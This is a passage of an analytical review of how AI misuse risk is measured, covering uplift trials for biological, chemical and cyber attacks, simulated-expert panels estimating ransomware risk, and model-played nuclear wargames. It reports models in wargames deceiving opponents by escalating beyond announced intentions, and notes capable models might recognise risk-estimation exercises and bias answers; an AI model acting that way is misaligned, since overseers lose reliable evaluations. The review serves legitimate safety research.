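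Few developers used to run such trials. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists a trial for only one of seven companies, Anthropic. Its groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon.

The trial that Gupta and colleagues ran for Amazon was far larger, with 527 non-experts writing plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Experts scored the plans without knowing who had used AI. Some participants used the model from the start, some never used it, and others wrote their plans without it on the first day and revised them with it on the second. To count as material uplift, an improvement had to be statistically significant, cover at least 10% of the scoring range and appear both in plans written from scratch and in revised ones.

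Only the radiological plans met that standard. Amazon then added safety training and filtering, and the model no longer exceeded the threshold in a retest. However, no group revised its plans on the second day without AI. Plans usually improve with another day's work, so some of the apparent benefit of revising with the model may come from the extra time. The comparison of plans written from scratch doesn't have this problem, so requiring a benefit in both comparisons gives some protection against a false alarm. But it also makes it easier to miss a model that helps only people starting from scratch.

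In Anthropic's trial of Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with PhD-level training had 16 hours to write a protocol for making a known virus. Graders looked for 18 errors, each serious enough to ruin the procedure. The 12 people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 errors, while the 10 using the older Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. The 6 people with only the internet did significantly worse than the Mythos group.

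A group that had used the still older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 errors, fewer than the Opus 4.6 group. Opus 4.6 is probably not the worse model. The Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three, and with about ten people in each group, a few stronger biologists could have produced the difference. This is also a reason to be cautious about the gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

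| Trial | Participants | Task | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Biology questions and coding | Several from 2025 | Accuracy up from about 5% to 17% |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Laboratory work | Several from mid-2025 | Core tasks completed by 4 of 77 with AI, 5 of 76 without |
| Aguirre and colleagues | 157 novices and technical people | Three attack chains | Several from 2025 | Mostly no significant uplift on whole chains |
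| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 laboratory novices | Laboratory work | ChatGPT o1 | Finished by 4 of 5 with AI, 3 of 5 without |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 non-experts | Written attack plans | Unreleased Amazon model | Material uplift for one of four weapon types |
| Anthropic | 28 biologists in three groups | Written virus protocol | Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview | Fewest serious errors with Mythos Preview |

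### Why the results differ

One explanation is that models help with thinking but not with manual work. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on the two February trials, argues that the mental barriers to dangerous biology are falling faster than the physical ones. The laboratory trial provides some evidence for this. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show good technique.

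Physical skill can't be the whole explanation, however. Growing cells takes careful handling, and the organisers expected it to be difficult, yet more than half of the control group managed it. Participants had much more trouble with a task that required choosing the right pieces of DNA, where the models often gave wrong answers. People with AI ordered materials sooner, but were no more likely than the controls to order the correct ones. Most people also failed RAND's challenges, which took place entirely on computers.

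The laboratory and cyber trials asked people to complete long sequences of steps in which one failure can end the attempt, while Zhang and colleagues scored mostly separate questions. Suppose a task has ten steps and AI raises the chance of passing each one from 70% to 80%. The chance of finishing then rises from about 3% to 11%, nearly a fourfold gain. But with 75 people per group, that means about two completions compared with eight, a difference that a trial could easily miss.

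How much a model appears to help also depends on what the control group is given. On one of Zhang and colleagues' coding tasks, both groups received the key scientific paper, and the AI group scored slightly lower than the controls (0.53 compared with 0.58). If finding the paper is the hard part, giving it to everyone removes much of what a model could contribute. The organisers also accidentally left out part of the instructions for this task, so the result is weak evidence on its own.

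The age of the models is probably the most important difference for anyone using these results now. The cyber trial and the two February biology trials all used chatbots from 2025, and the Los Alamos pilot used an older one. RAND's retest shows how quickly a finding of little uplift can go out of date. The laboratory result may have gone out of date more slowly because some of the obstacles were physical, but a newer model might well avoid the mistakes about DNA.

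Users' skill with AI could matter as well. Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of training in how to use language models, and people in the AI group then used anywhere from almost no tokens (pieces of text) to 1.4 million. They write that heavier users did no better at growing cells, but their estimated odds ratio was 1.39 in favor of heavier users, and its interval of 0.71 to 2.73 is too wide to rule out a substantial benefit.

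It is unclear whether a model helps people more if they have a little scientific training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that it does, because people with university-level biology can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. RAND's results weakly suggest that novices gain more. Both could be true, because trained people don't need help with easy tasks and novices may not be able to use help with hard ones.

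In its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic tried to keep participants' lack of skill with models from affecting the results by pairing each of five PhD biologists with an expert at using them. Each team had a defensive task, planning how to protect a crop against an engineered disease. Graders couldn't reliably tell the plans of the two teams with plant-disease specialists from those of the three teams with general microbiologists. This suggests that a skilled operator and a strong model can make up for much of a biologist's missing specialist knowledge. But five teams is a small sample, and because every team had both a model and an operator, the exercise can't show how much either contributed.

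### The model alone and the model in someone's hands

Testing a model on its own is much cheaper than a trial, so evaluators often use its solo score to judge how much it could help a person. That score can be too high or too low. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability $m$. The user accepts a correct answer with probability $a$ and a wrong one with probability $b$. After rejecting an answer, the user finds the right one with probability $h$. The chance that the user ends up with a correct answer is

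$$ma + h\left[m(1-a) + (1-m)(1-b)\right].$$

Suppose a model is right half the time. A novice who can't tell good answers from bad might accept 60% of both and find the right answer after only 10% of rejections. The novice would then score 34%, well below the model's 50%. A trained user who accepts 90% of the correct answers but only 30% of the wrong ones, and finds the right answer after 30% of rejections, would score 57%.

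In Zhang and colleagues' trial, the models usually scored higher alone than novices did with their help. On a test of molecular biology, the best model scored 0.49 by itself, while novices with access to models scored 0.25. On another set, the scores were 0.61 and 0.42. The novices would have done better by copying the best model's answers, although they had no easy way to know which model was best.

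Novices with AI scored 0.28 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, while the best model working alone scored 0.21. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that working back and forth with a model is especially valuable on open-ended problems. Another possible explanation is that some participants found the exam questions online, which led the organisers to stop that part early. The comparison also covers only 18 questions, each attempted by one participant.

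*Beyond Automation* (2026) gives a better example of a solo score that may be too low. It studied penetration testing, which means breaking into a system with its owner's permission, by comparing 40 people, some with an AI coding agent and some with no AI. When the researchers ran the same agent alone against the same network, it failed to get a foothold on any internal machine. They concluded that getting deeper into the network was still difficult without a human. A solo test could therefore have made this agent look harmless even though a skilled person might have found it useful.

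Anthropic's virus-protocol trial had a different result again. Mythos Preview averaged 4.0 serious errors in five runs working alone as an agent and 4.3 when 12 biologists used it, which is no real difference with so few runs and people. If biologists add so little to a written protocol, the solo test is a cheaper substitute for that part of the trial.

None of these solo scores covers physical work. Hong and colleagues also point out that experts write most benchmark questions, using technical terms that a novice might not know. A model can answer such questions perfectly and still be of little use to someone who wouldn't have thought to ask them.

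An evaluator who wants to know the most an attacker could do should test the agent both alone and with a novice guiding it, and use the higher result. If the agent does better alone, using the lower score from the trial with novices means assuming that attackers will keep interfering when they could leave it to work.

### What volunteers lack

Participants give up sooner than a committed attacker would, partly because of the trials' rules. Zhang and colleagues let participants stop if they had made no real progress since the last half-hourly check. Those who answered the written questions earned an hourly wage with no bonus for correct answers. Hong and colleagues paid an hourly rate plus a completion bonus, but banned studying the subject outside the sessions. In RAND's trial, people had eight hours, while a real attacker could continue the next day.

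Attackers can also break rules and spend money. Hong and colleagues' participants could read internet forums but couldn't post on them or message anybody. An attacker could ask a chemist friend, lie to a supplier or hire someone. The commentary *From Protocol to Pipette* describes a hypothetical novice who designs an experiment with AI and has a commercial laboratory carry it out. It says the laboratory barriers would then largely disappear. That seems too strong, because the novice would still need a correct design and a laboratory that didn't become suspicious. No trial has tested this route.

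In other ways, volunteers have an easier task than attackers. Hong and colleagues supplied the equipment and materials, so participants did not have to acquire them or set up a laboratory. Participants also did not have to hide what they were doing. A trial can therefore overstate how many people would succeed in the real world, even while it understates what the most determined could do.

The effect on uplift is less obvious, since a determined person would also do better without AI. Suppose a model doubles everyone's odds of success. Half-hearted volunteers with a 5% chance of succeeding alone would then have about a 10% chance, while determined people with a 30% chance would have a 46% chance, a much larger gain in percentage points. In that case, a trial with volunteers would understate the uplift for serious attackers.

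RAND's result suggests that trials with novices could also overstate how much AI would help a determined attacker. If AI helped the novices partly by motivating them to continue, a determined attacker wouldn't need that part of the help and would gain less than the novices did. But the same effect could create new attackers by keeping people going who would otherwise have lost interest.

Organisers can correct some of this. Gupta and colleagues gave each participant a profile of about one page describing an attacker's life, radicalisation and motives, based on real cases. This may help people plan from the attacker's point of view, but it can't make them care about the outcome. Because everyone received a profile, the trial can't show whether the profiles changed the plans. The experimenters also chose the weapon and the target, so the profiles couldn't influence the choices where motives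 probably matter most.

Removing the model's refusals is a better correction, because it makes up for volunteers who lack the time or willingness to get around safeguards. More training with AI, or an expert operator like those in Anthropic's exercise, makes up for lack of practice. A researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out that studies often measure how well people use AI today, when the safety question is how well they will use a model in the years after its release. This is especially important for a model like Reflection AI's Beam, because a developer can't take back weights people have already downloaded.

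A harder problem is that dangerous people may be rare. If one person in 100 has the talent and persistence to get far with a model's help, a group of 77 has only a 54% chance of including anyone like that, and a group of ten has a 10% chance. Even then, one person's result will barely change the average. Organisers can report the best results as well as the average, as Anthropic did when it noted that the best Mythos Preview protocol still had two serious errors. They could also recruit for persistence, for example by inviting only people who had finished a long and tedious qualifying task.

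Organisers of a trial could measure the effect of motivation directly by offering a large prize for success to half of the people with AI and half of those without it. If the prize raised success equally in both groups, the difference in motivation between volunteers and attackers would matter less for estimates of uplift. If it raised success mainly among people with AI, trials with flat hourly pay would understate the risk. A prize wouldn't reproduce an attacker's grievance or fear of the police, but it would show whether estimates of uplift rise or fall as people try harder.

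## Can simulated experts estimate how likely an attack is to succeed?

A trial with volunteers can measure how often people complete a task, but not how many criminals would attempt it, how often they would try, or how much damage they would do. Estimating the total harm from misuse also requires those numbers, which mostly have to come from real or simulated experts.

### Multiplying the parts of an attack

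SaferAI, an organisation that studies how to manage AI risks, has published a detailed set of such estimates. Its December 2025 report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, covers nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each one, the expected damage per year is

$$R = N \times f \times \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i \times D,$$

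where $N$ is the number of attackers, $f$ is how many attempts each makes per year, $p_i$ is the chance of passing step $i$ after passing the one before, and $D$ is the average damage from a successful attack.

The steps come from the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue. In a ransomware attack on a small company, they include getting into the network, gaining higher privileges and moving between machines. The researchers first use sources such as police and industry reports to estimate every number for a world without useful AI. Experts then estimate how each number would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve security puzzles of a given difficulty. The puzzles come from two public benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench.

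Splitting the attack into steps shows where attackers get stuck. SaferAI's summary of the project, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, reports that in the ransomware model, gaining privileges was a bigger obstacle than moving between machines for attackers without AI, but a smaller one for attackers using the AI of late 2025. This could help a company decide which defences to buy.

However, errors in the step estimates compound when the estimates are multiplied. Suppose an attack has six steps and each has a 0.80 chance of success, so the chance of completing all six is $0.80^6$, or about 0.26. An estimator who puts every step 6% too low, at 0.752, would get 0.18, which is about 31% too low. If the estimator put three steps 6% too high and three 6% too low, the result would be only about 1% off. Small errors in the same direction can therefore distort the result more than larger errors that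 cancel out.

### Nine people and five personas

For the ransomware model, SaferAI approached 43 security experts, and nine agreed to take part in a modified Delphi study. For each number, the experts worked alone and wrote down a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, how confident they were that the truth lay between them, and their reasons. Experienced forecasters then ran an online meeting where the experts discussed their disagreements, and afterwards each expert estimated again alone. In a classic Delphi study, they would have seen only an anonymous summary of the first round.

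The model had ten factors and five levels of AI capability, so each expert had to make 50 sets of estimates per round. This took eight weeks and cost $10,000 for just one of the nine scenarios. Some of the human panel's estimates were also odd. One expert's estimate for attackers with AI was a third of the figure for attackers without it, and another expert gave the same answer at every level of capability.

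SaferAI estimated the other eight scenarios with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which played five security experts with different backgrounds. Each persona worked out what solving a given puzzle would involve, considered what that implied about real attacks, and gave its estimates. The team used only one round because a second had made little difference in early tests, so this was not really a Delphi study. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

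The team also ran the simulated panel on the ransomware model to compare its estimates with those of the nine people. The simulated estimates of the chances of success were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. The report doesn't specify whether these are relative differences or percentage points. The same paragraph describes estimates of quantities as up to 70% lower, which can only be relative, so the 6% is more naturally read as relative too.

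The distinction between a relative reduction and a percentage-point reduction matters most for difficult steps. If six steps each have a 30% chance of success, lowering each chance by a relative 6% still reduces the overall chance by 31%. But lowering each by six percentage points, to 24%, reduces the overall chance by 74%.

The panels disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, and the simulated estimates were often lower. Total damage is estimated by multiplying these quantities, so if a simulated panel's figures for attackers, attempts and damage per attack were each half the human panel's, its total would be one-eighth as large. In SaferAI's comparison, the human panel in some cases expected AI to increase total risk by more than ten times as much as the simulated panel did. The 6% figure is therefore a poor guide to how closely the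 panels agreed on total risk, which is what a regulator would care about.

Part of the reason is that a probability can't go above 1, while the number of attackers has no such limit. But the number of attackers and the number of attempts they make also depend on what attackers decide, which a benchmark of security puzzles can't measure.

The simulated experts also disagreed less with one another than the human experts did. Their estimates of risk didn't always rise with capability, even though they were told that the AI could solve every easier puzzle as well. This may be partly justified, since an easier puzzle can be more relevant to a particular step of an attack. The human experts saw all the puzzles together, which may have encouraged them to give steadily rising numbers.

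A stranger result came from two of the scenarios that only the simulated panel estimated, espionage by leading states and ransomware against large companies. There, the AI of late 2025 appeared to make attackers *less* dangerous than having no AI at all. The simulated experts argued that AI tools would get in the way of such skilled attackers, which is possible. But some of the fall may come from how the method handles uncertainty. For a quantity with lowest value $a$, most likely value $m$ and highest value $b$, it calculates the mean as

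$$\mu = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6}.$$

Suppose the lowest, most likely and highest values without AI are 5, 10 and 105, with a mean of 25. A simulated expert thinks AI would raise the most likely value to 12, but gives a range of only 8 to 16. The mean then falls by about half, to 12, even though the most likely value has risen by a fifth. SaferAI found that its simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original ones, which would have this effect.

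### The same questions for different models

In "Scalable Delphi" (February 2026), Lorenz and Fritz kept more of the original procedure, including a second round and a model that mediated between five personas. Fritz also co-wrote SaferAI's report, so the two projects aren't fully independent.

Lorenz and Fritz first tested whether the panel could predict benchmark scores. They took published results for AI agents on three security benchmarks, hid one score at a time and had the panel estimate it from the rest. The correlations between estimates and true scores were 0.87 to 0.95 for panels built on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. A later version of the paper, with five models, reports 0.91 to 0.98.

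The average error on Cybench was under five percentage points for both of the original models. A high correlation alone wouldn't show that the estimates were accurate, because estimates that were all double the truth would correlate perfectly. Memory doesn't explain the accuracy, since the two models' errors were 4.2 and 2.7 times as large when they had to recall the Cybench scores without seeing the other results.

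The panel's advantage on two of the benchmarks is less impressive than it looks, because the paper compares it with guessing the average of the other agents' scores. That guess has a correlation of −1 with the true scores, because leaving out a high score lowers the average of the rest and leaving out a low score raises it. Almost any informed guess would do better. The comparison on BountyBench is fairer. A simple average for each type of task reached a correlation of 0.79 there, while the two panels reached 0.92 and 0.94.

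Predicting benchmark scores is also much easier than predicting attacks. The panel saw how similar agents had done on the same tasks and read a description of the agent whose score it had to predict, so it could place that agent between a slightly better one and a slightly worse one. There is no comparable set of results for ransomware gangs. A company may also change its defences after an attack, whereas benchmark tasks stay the same.

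The second test used an earlier study in which two panels of human experts estimated the chance that someone could develop working malware with an AI's help. The chance without AI was set at 25%, and the experts considered five levels of capability. The GPT-5.1 panel differed from human Panel A by an average of 5.0 percentage points, while the two human panels differed from each other by 16.6.

Lorenz and Fritz present this as a good sign, but the same figures imply that the GPT-5.1 panel was at least 11.6 points from Panel B. The Opus 4.1 panel was 12.8 points from Panel A, and its estimates were generally higher. Panel B's estimates were generally lower than Panel A's, so the Opus panel and Panel B may have been nearly 30 points apart. When human panels disagree this much, a simulated panel can match one of them without being close to the truth.

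The personas made little difference. Replacing the five security backgrounds with one generic forecaster persona changed the estimates by an average of 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Opus 4.1, while the two models' estimates differed by at least 7.8 points. Five personas on one model are therefore much less independent than five separate experts, and even panels built on different models may share errors, as Zerhoudi found with survey answers.

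The later version of the paper also reran SaferAI's ransomware study. These are the median estimates after the second round, for an AI that can solve the hardest puzzles:

| | Starting figure without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Attempts per year in total | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

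The last row multiplies the medians in the first two, so it is only a rough guide. By that measure, the GPT-5.1 panel's estimate of the number of attempts was about 30% lower than the human experts' estimate, and the Opus panel's was 13 times as high. SaferAI had found that its simulated experts resembled the more cautious human ones. That evidently depends on the model, so an analyst can't just scale up every simulated panel's estimates.

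The panels' written reasons don't help much in choosing between their estimates. In the second round, both panels mentioned limits such as law enforcement and a crowded criminal market in every answer to these questions. Yet in the first round, GPT-5.1's estimates implied that AI would multiply the number of attackers by about 2.7, while Opus's implied about 18. This is a problem for the whole approach, because a Delphi study is supposed to let readers judge an estimate by the reasoning behind it.

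### A misread question

Lorenz and Fritz found the cause of one disagreement between the human and simulated experts, over the size of ransoms. According to the instructions, 30% of victims pay, and the average payment is $550,000. The human experts thought the question was about the $550,000. Four of the five personas in each simulated panel multiplied the two numbers and started from about $165,000, the average across all victims. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every persona started within 6% of $550,000.

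The second round made the mistake worse in the Opus panel. The one persona that had started from $550,000 saw that the other estimates were much lower and cut its own from $575,000 to $275,000, saying that it was an outlier and should moderate its answer. Human experts can also give in to a majority, but this case shows that a panel can converge because its members copy a shared mistake.

The misreading might also explain part of SaferAI's original result. SaferAI's simulated estimates of quantities were "lower by up to 70%", and $165,000 is exactly 70% below $550,000. The match could be a coincidence, since SaferAI used a different model and its own prompts, but checking the saved answers would settle the question.

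Rerunning the ransomware study with GPT-5.1 cost about $11 and took less than 11 minutes, so Lorenz and Fritz could change the wording and try again. Researchers are unlikely to recruit nine experts for another eight weeks to test one ambiguous sentence. The best current use of simulated experts may be to find badly worded questions before a human panel sees them.

### Agreement with experts and accuracy about attackers

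The experts may be wrong about attackers, so matching them isn't strong evidence that an AI model's estimates are accurate. SaferAI hasn't yet compared its risk models with data on real incidents, and Lorenz and Fritz accept that the quantities they most want to estimate can't be observed directly. Records of real attacks are incomplete because victims often keep quiet and criminals rarely publicise their failures. The AI models have also learned from many of the threat reports that experts read, so they could agree with the experts because both repeat the same mistake.

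A simulated panel that perfectly reproduced experts' answers would also reproduce their mistakes. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters about when AI would reach certain capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. According to a summary of the study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*, respondents did not expect these capabilities until at least 2030, although AI had already reached some of them.

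A better test would use questions whose answers will soon be known. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a survey in which 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted the results of a laboratory trial with novices. Simulated experts could make the same predictions, as long as their training data predates the results. Researchers could then see which panel was more accurate, rather than how closely the two agreed.

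The workshop report *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* suggests using uplift trials to check individual parts of a risk model. For example, a trial could test a panel's estimate that AI raises a novice's chance of passing some step from 20% to 40%. But this would test $p_i$, on which simulated and human experts already roughly agree. No trial can show how many people would choose to become ransomware criminals.

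### Asking about the total directly

Some critics doubt that the total should be built from so many small estimates. In the discussion of SaferAI's summary, a commenter called Fabien argues that experts would do better if they were given a description of the new AI system and asked how much damage it would cause in a year. Experts usually know far more about a system than its benchmark scores. They can allow for effects that the multiplication leaves out, such as more criminals joining in when attacks become profitable, or companies spending more on defence after heavy losses.

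These effects can outweigh the ones in the model. Suppose there are 100 attacks a year, 5% succeed and each success costs $1 million, so the expected damage is $5 million. If AI doubles the success rate, a model like SaferAI's would predict $10 million. But if the higher profits also attract twice as many attacks, the damage is $20 million. If companies then improve their defences until only 4% of attacks succeed, the damage falls to $8 million. The National Research Council made a similar criticism in 2008, that fixed probabilities don't account for how attackers react.

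Jakub Krys of SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier to answer. He worries that each expert would imagine a different scenario if asked a broad question. He also cited older research which found that breaking a question into parts improves estimates. Defenders also need to know which step of an attack contributes most to the total damage, and a single figure for that total would not show this. But Krys conceded that combining the narrow answers might lose whatever accuracy they gain, and that the models' biggest drawback is probably that they are fixed.

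Fabien's best reply is that if experts agree on every narrow question but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the parts fit together. Combining only their narrow answers, with a formula the organisers chose, hides that disagreement. Krys answered that experts may disagree about the total only because they are imagining different scenarios. Both could be right, and neither has tested their explanation.

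Direct estimates also have weaknesses. In the biology survey, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached certain capabilities, and it is hard to know what evidence would show that either number was wrong. Still, though SaferAI's approach is better for finding bottlenecks, Fabien's seems better for estimating the total, because a formula that leaves out how attackers and defenders react can be badly wrong even when every input is right.

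Krys wants to collect both kinds of estimate and use the direct ones to correct the detailed model, but SaferAI has lacked the time and money to pay experts. Simulated experts could produce a first version cheaply. If the same panel's direct estimate were ten times the product of its narrow ones, at least one of the estimates would have to be wrong, and researchers could discover this without data on real attacks.

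### Views at the 2026 workshop

The 22 experts at the workshop on risk modelling were divided about simulated experts. Some objected that the method is new and unproven, but there was also strong interest in testing it, mainly because human experts are scarce. The workshop's report ranks comparing models as estimators above comparing prompts. The gap between GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 on the number of attackers supports that ranking. Several of the report's authors work at SaferAI, so they have a stake in the method, though they discuss its problems at length.

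One of those problems is circularity, since the systems making the estimates are closely related to the ones being assessed. According to the report, more capable models might recognise such an exercise and give biased answers. Using a rival company's model would remove only the most obvious conflict of interest. Policymakers might also trust a simulated panel less than a human one, even if its forecasts were equally good.

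Most current risk models treat their inputs as independent, whoever estimates them. But an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Ten inputs form 45 pairs that might be related, and estimating all those relationships could add more uncertainty than it removes.

Participants also pointed out that a handful of scenarios covers only part of what attackers might do, so the total may be closer to a lower bound on the risk. A lower bound is enough for deciding which defence to fund first, but a developer who wants to show that a model is safe to release needs an upper bound. Adding more simulated experts to the same nine scenarios won't produce one.

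## What do wargames played by models say about human opponents?

In a wargame, each side can respond to the other, whereas risk models like SaferAI's keep the attacker's choices fixed even when the defender changes course. Players take the roles of opposing leaders, read a briefing on a crisis and choose their moves. An umpire or a set of rules determines what happens, and the players choose again.

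In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who study nuclear escalation and wargaming, distinguish wargames that train people from those that try to answer a question, such as how a crisis over Taiwan might unfold. Nuclear strategists rely on wargames because they have no nuclear war between states to study. Panda and Reddie think the players' reasons matter as much as their moves. Organisers question players afterwards to learn, for example, which intelligence they ignored or whether working in a team made them more aggressive.

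A model plays by reading the same briefing as a human player, usually with a list of permitted moves, and replying with a move and a justification. Software applies the rules, adds the result to the game history and prompts the model for its next move. Models can play every role, so a researcher can run hundreds of games in the time it takes to gather a few officials in one room.

### Experts and models in the same crisis

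*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) provides the closest comparison with people. In the study, 214 national security experts (107 in earlier versions) formed 48 teams to advise a US president in a fictional crisis. Chinese militia boats had gathered near an American carrier group by the Taiwan Strait. Each team first decided when the ships could fire and whether to use a new AI-enabled weapon. It then had to plan a response after learning that the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties.

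GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game separately. Each model wrote the discussion for a whole team of six invented advisers, with backgrounds modelled on those of the human players, and then stated the team's decision. For 16 of the 21 possible actions, there was no statistically significant difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the experts chose them. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so by this count the weakest model was the closest to the experts. With 48 human teams, though, the comparison could miss fairly large differences.

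All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon do the targeting. Telling the models the president's priorities, which included avoiding escalation, made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire on the Chinese vessels.

The discussions were much less lifelike than the decisions. The simulated advisers made short statements and rarely disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Instructing them to debate did not help. The researchers also found no significant effect on a team's choices when they described all its advisers as strict pacifists or all as aggressive sociopaths. This is a bad result for anyone who wants to simulate a particular enemy, and it resembles what happened when one model played five hacker groups.

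The amount of discussion affected the models' choices. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came closer to the experts' level of aggression when they wrote out a discussion first, while GPT-4o overshot it. Lamparth and colleagues set the length of discussion for their main comparison after seeing these results, so some of the similarity to people may come from tuning.

All three models are now obsolete, and the study is best read as history. Newer models can probably write a better argument between advisers, but repeating the study with them still wouldn't show how well experts or models play an opponent, because the Chinese side followed a script. The study only compares how they play the American side.

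### Newer comparisons with people

In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) compared six newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2, with MBA students in four crisis exercises. Each group of students played one country or organisation and, in each round, chose one economic, one security and one political action, with three to six options for each. The models made the same choice as the students 25 to 54% of the time in the first round and 16 to 33% in the second.

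The models' second-round choices matched the students' about as often as random picks would, which is 17 to 33% of the time with three to six options. Solopova and colleagues suggest that models update their strategies differently from people as a crisis develops. A simpler explanation is that the models chose their second moves without knowing what had happened after the first. Each model had to give its choices for both rounds in a single answer, whereas the students discussed the first round's results before choosing again. The second-round figures are also lower because they leave out the exercise with the highest agreement, about a wildfire, which had only one round.

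The first-round figures are more useful, but they have no human baseline. The number of decisions in the data implies that only one group of students played each role, so nobody knows how often a second group would have agreed with the first. If two groups of students would agree half the time, the best models matched the students' decisions as often as another group of students would have.

The models mostly justified their choices by appealing to stability and cooperation, and little of their reasoning was openly adversarial. This looks similar to how models tone down malice when they play villains. However, the most common category of justification, "strategic stability and de-escalation", also covers deterrence and signals to adversaries, so some of the reasoning in it may have been tougher than the label suggests.

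Studies of simpler games give more reason to expect models and people to play differently. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) lists 15 studies that compare language models with people in strategic games, and each reports at least one measurable difference. In one such game, Colonel Blotto, players divide their forces among several battlefields. *Not Yet* (Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues, 2026) found that people outperformed models at Colonel Blotto in tournaments with more than 200 human participants.

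### Twenty-one nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), the study that attracted the most attention, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers against each other. Each model played each rival six times and itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. No humans played, so the study can't show whether people would have played the same game differently.

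On each turn, the model first assessed the situation, its opponent's credibility and its own judgment. It then forecast the opponent's next move. Finally, it announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the stated intention. Both sides moved at the same time.

The 30 possible actions formed a ladder from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each had a number that the models couldn't see:

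| Action | Hidden value |
|---|---|
| Complete surrender | −95 |
| Return to pre-crisis positions | 0 |
| All-out conventional war | 100 |
| Nuclear signalling | 125 |
| Limited nuclear strike | 450 |
| Threat to destroy major cities | 850 |
| All-out nuclear war | 1,000 |

Actions at 125 or above also had a 5 to 15% chance of accidentally landing one to three steps higher. Only the side that took the action knew the increase was an accident.

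Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76%. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times accidents escalated slightly less extreme choices by GPT-5.2. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the ladder, even when losing badly.

The models also misled each other. When the stakes were low, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time. At higher levels of escalation, it usually went further than it had announced. Payne argues that this behaviour shows strategic sophistication, including the ability to reason about what an opponent believes. That seems fair, and the behaviour is evidence against the idea that safety-trained models can only act as nice opponents.

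The 95% figure is the share of games in which either side reached 450 or higher. That range includes two threats, at 850 and 950, that don't involve firing anything. Payne's other figures imply that moves at 450 or above were rare, making up between 5% and 11% of the 658 moves the models made.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 76 crisis scenarios as single multiple-choice questions, with different countries in the leading role. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers. Game length helps reconcile this with Payne's results. Payne's games lasted 31 moves on average, and small chances add up over many moves, just as they do over an attacker's repeated attempts. If each move independently had a 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games that long would include it.

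The gap between 47% and 95% is still large, but much smaller than the gap between 2% and 95%. Models in the benchmark also threatened nuclear force in 8 to 22% of answers, far more often than they used it. That study has no human answers either.

Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and a model gave the same answer every time on only 43% of the escalation prompts. Payne generally ran each pairing once per scenario, so another run of the same game might have gone differently. He acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics.

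### What the rules rewarded

Payne's rules gave territory to whichever side escalated more. Leaving aside some adjustments, the change in territory each turn follows

$$\Delta T \propto a_A - a_B,$$

where $a_A$ and $a_B$ are the hidden values of the two sides' actions. A side that got five points ahead won outright. In one game between two copies of Claude, the side that was almost four points behind threatened to destroy cities (850) while its opponent made a smaller nuclear threat (350). The side that had been losing won the game that turn.

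The rules also counted a threat against cities as only 350 until somebody had fired a nuclear weapon, so a player who wanted the full benefit of threatening had a reason to fire a small one first. Fighting wore down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths didn't lower a player's score. A player who made a concession lost territory unless the opponent conceded more. The models couldn't see the formula, but they could see the territory balance and work out what moved it. GPT-5.2 called territory "the only victory metric".

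The briefings also favored escalation. One told both sides that the first to strike would probably survive, and that success "requires decisive nuclear action". Another said that backing down would make allies defect. The models may have made no concessions simply because they understood the game's incentives. Payne finds the absence of concessions "somewhat alarming" and suggests that training may have made models unable to capitulate, but his experiment didn't include a version in which conceding was a good idea.

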